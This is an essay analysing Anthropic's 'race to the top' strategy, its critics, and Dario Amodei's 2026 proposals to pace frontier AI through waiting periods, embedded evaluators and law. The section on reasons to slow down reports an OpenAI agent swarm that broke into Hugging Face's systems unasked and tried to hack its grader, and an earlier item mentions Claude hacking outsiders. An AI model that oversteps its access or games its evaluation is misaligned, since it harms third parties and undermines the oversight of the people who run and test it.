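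Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) found this explanation unsatisfactory in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, and that although people expect some compromise in it, these terms were bad.

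Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, also thought the explanation missed the main issue. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was, and Amodei replied on X on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the list and summarises the answers.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house team designing chips | Ordinary business, from before his call for slower progress |
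| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business, from before the call |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business, from before the call |
| Massive use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, from before the call |
| The third RSP, without the unilateral commitment to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside the RSP, with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
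| A letter to Congress that put incidents of Claude hacking outsiders down to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The draft bill, which would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled it better |

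Amodei took responsibility for the letter, the comment and the bill, though he seemed to regard some errors as unavoidable. His November essay is more moderate than the comment about second place. In a footnote, he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. His answer about ordinary business is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, but the ordinary business of a frontier company also speeds up the field.

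He then gave nine decisions from the past year that he says hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One concerned its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He also listed Anthropic's part in SB 53, its biological safeguards, his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", its dispute with the Department of War, its support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its long public reports on its models, and a contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

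The list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, although he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The list is weaker evidence that the race to the top works, because that requires rivals to follow. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, and Amodei says that rivals use the strictness of the biological safeguards against Anthropic. SB 53 did change what rivals must do, but it is a law, so it doesn't show that they follow Anthropic's example voluntarily.

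### Speed, trust and control

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in November 2026. In this open letter, Zarkesh (2026) finds it hard to justify the company's net impact on the world. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same) as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and that it also helped China through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

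Zarkesh worries even more about trust. Anthropic justifies staying ahead partly by its distrust of whoever would lead otherwise, so its staff have a reason to think badly of competitors, because a more charitable view would make their own speed harder to defend. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, makes a related charge from outside the company, that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Zarkesh also thinks that setting an example may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

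Zarkesh still gives Anthropic much credit for its safety precedents, its published research and recent sacrifices such as admitting embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with employee-like access). Zarkesh also praises OpenAI for publishing its models' pretraining losses, which labs normally guard closely, with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, but allows that OpenAI may have had competitive reasons too. Even so, this looks like a move in a race to the top by a company other than Anthropic. Amodei doesn't seem to have answered the letter, though in his November essay he admits "many mistakes" while maintaining that the record validates the strategy.

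Mowshowitz objects to where the race leads as well as to its speed. In his response to the November essay, he writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to run both races. That might be a fair exchange if the top were safe, but Mowshowitz considers it "woefully inadequate" and thinks rivals who matched Anthropic perfectly would still be in great danger. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can run the race to the top from second place. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The two disagree about how hard the technical problem is, which evidence about whether rivals imitate Anthropic can't settle.

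Other critics focus on what a company owes the public if it believes its own warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a joint statement criticizing Anthropic because it warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether being able to build a technology more safely than competitors can justify building it when it threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Amodei can point to the call for slower progress he had made two months earlier.

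In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct a strategy close to what Amodei denies. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause, use its lead for alignment research, and finally complete an intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that secures the world against dangerous AI. CA23's first objection is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. Amodei's denial doesn't rule out this reading, since CA23 bases it on what the company does.

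CA23 is severely critical of Anthropic but grants it six points. It accepts that lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and that Anthropic has one of very few complete plans for it. In its view, the plan might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, and the moral failings of present-day humans might give Anthropic a reason to gather power. CA23 also says that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. It thinks Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been, but disputes whether this influence is worth the downsides.

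Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of nearly the opposite: using fear to keep others out. In June 2025 he said that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. The following month, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Amodei about the charge that he wants to control the industry. Amodei called it an outrageous lie and said he had never suggested that Anthropic should be the only builder. He cited the race to the top as proof, since it depends on other companies adopting what Anthropic gives away.

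Huang has a commercial interest in the argument, because Amodei wants to restrict sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Anthropic could also gain from rules that smaller competitors find hard to meet. Amodei answers that the laws he supports are meant to spare them, and Lawfare notes that he cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this frees them from the burden of compliance. They may be right, but supporting these laws would be a poor way for Anthropic to take control of the industry, because they bind it along with OpenAI and Google.

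## The 2026 call to slow AI development

In January 2026, Amodei thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable. In June, he worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions could not act fast enough, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes slowing AI development.

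He calls this "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. An open letter that summer had already used the term. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach a given level of capability. Under that definition, a pacing measure should be judged by how much delay it produces.

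### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei's first reason is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. He says this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer, and that AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Later evidence supports him, at least for Anthropic. METR, an evaluation group, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI.

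His second reason is that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and more as AI becomes more powerful. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

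ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the system went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". This is in tension with what Amodei wrote in January, when he criticized the pessimists for assuming that an AI pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly. He now described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". The pessimists had predicted this kind of behaviour, though one incident doesn't prove them right about AI in general.

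### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, by contrast, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

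Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He doesn't seem to put a number on the reduction. His words would fit a fall from 25 percent to either 12 or 2 percent, but those reductions would justify very different sacrifices.

Amodei's argument against the 2023 pause is stronger for laboratory research than for politics. Legislators and diplomats need years to agree, and they could have started before there were dangerous models to study. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

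### Three steps and who can take them

The first step, which a company can take alone, is to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step in September, offering evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings, and has since begun working with them. Amodei also wants governments to require other frontier companies to provide this access.

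The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They could begin on their own, but Amodei says some agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

Only governments can take the third step, coordination with authoritarian states, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement Amodei has in mind. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. His precedent is the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

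The first responses were supportive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing to anything. In *AI*, a post in his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) recalls that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and that Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

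### The antitrust problem

American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain competition, and a pact to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would have to permit the talks but not join them. The EU cannot offer an equivalent waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver or for legislation.

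On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and an injunction. They have no leaked documents. They argue that Amodei publicly proposed the agreement, that Altman publicly accepted it, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed it by saying the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

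The plaintiffs may struggle to show that companies that agreed AI should slow down also agreed to slow it. Even so, section 1 covers only agreements, so the suit gives each company a reason to prefer small steps taken alone to larger ones taken together. Opponents of an exemption don't necessarily oppose the talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure the talks.

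### The November essay

In the second pacing essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives them in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
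3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

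The essay also addresses the two main complaints about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. The government could now block a model, and federal law would mostly set minimum requirements that states could exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about the states, and also that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from liability for harm. The legislation's prospects in Congress are uncertain, even though Democrats will control both houses from January. A Columbia professor whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything that passes.

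Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms the 14 days and the 60 to 90 days proposed for law. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if the model's security and alignment are not good enough by then.

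*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards.

### How much time the measures buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but doubts it is long enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays from the group's model of AI progress. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

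| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime and Anthropic's next model will benefit from it. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher that day, which suggests that investors didn't mind.

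Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress at all happens during the waits. The wait then buys

6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. By the same sum, 60 to 90 days would buy 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. But companies would go on making progress with people and older models during each wait, which is probably why Lifland's estimates are so much lower. On those estimates, even the longer wait falls well short of a year. The fifth principle would have to supply the rest, and Amodei has attached no number to it.

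### Should the companies stop instead?

Amodei says that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Amodei could be right that safe AI is possible even if it is a decade away, so his belief doesn't settle how long to wait.

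The lost benefits are a serious objection to stopping AI development. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Each year of delay would therefore mean more deaths. But he already accepts some of that loss by asking for a slowdown, and a catastrophe could prevent the cures that a pause would only postpone. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent stop but weaker against a pause of a few years.

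China also worries the White House. Amodei answers that the United States can slow down safely if it blocks exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, denies China remote access to data centres, protects model weights and cracks down on distillation. But he also says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 12 to 24 months would use up that lead and could leave American models a year or more behind, unless the controls widened the lead or China slowed down too. Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down somewhat anyway, but the United States could not count on that.

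Lifland concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei also wants a deal, but he would seek it while development continues. Amodei's order is safer if China would exploit a pause, but Lifland's is better if only a pause would persuade China to take the United States seriously.

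Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. None of Amodei's three reasons fully explains why Anthropic waits 14 days when he recommends at least 60 for everybody. A single 60-day wait would be shorter than the lead over China, although repeated waits would exceed it. Even a single wait could erase most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google.

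### Who sets the pace

Dave Karpf objects to letting companies decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written after the first essay, he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. The law gives bank supervisors their power, whereas evaluators invited by a company may hope for jobs there. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at Enron. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) also supports regulation but opposes leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

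Karpf overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay already called on governments to make evaluators compulsory. The November essay goes further and says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed is also some evidence that evaluators will publish awkward facts, though investors may have seen the finding as good news. Karpf has a stronger point about revision. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, and Amodei describes the new voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

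### Pacing and the race to the top

Amodei presents pacing as a way to encourage the race to the top. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators appears to show the strategy working, but OpenAI had already been discussing pacing internally for weeks, so the promise may owe less to imitation than it seems. Admitting evaluators also doesn't by itself slow a company down.

To slow AI development, Amodei no longer relies on example. He writes that a single company's defection would be enough to endanger the public, and he asks Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. He has supported some regulation since 2023, but asking the law to limit the speed of progress is new, and by doing so he concedes that example alone was not enough. A company that slows down by itself gives up its lead, which Amodei says gives its example the most force.
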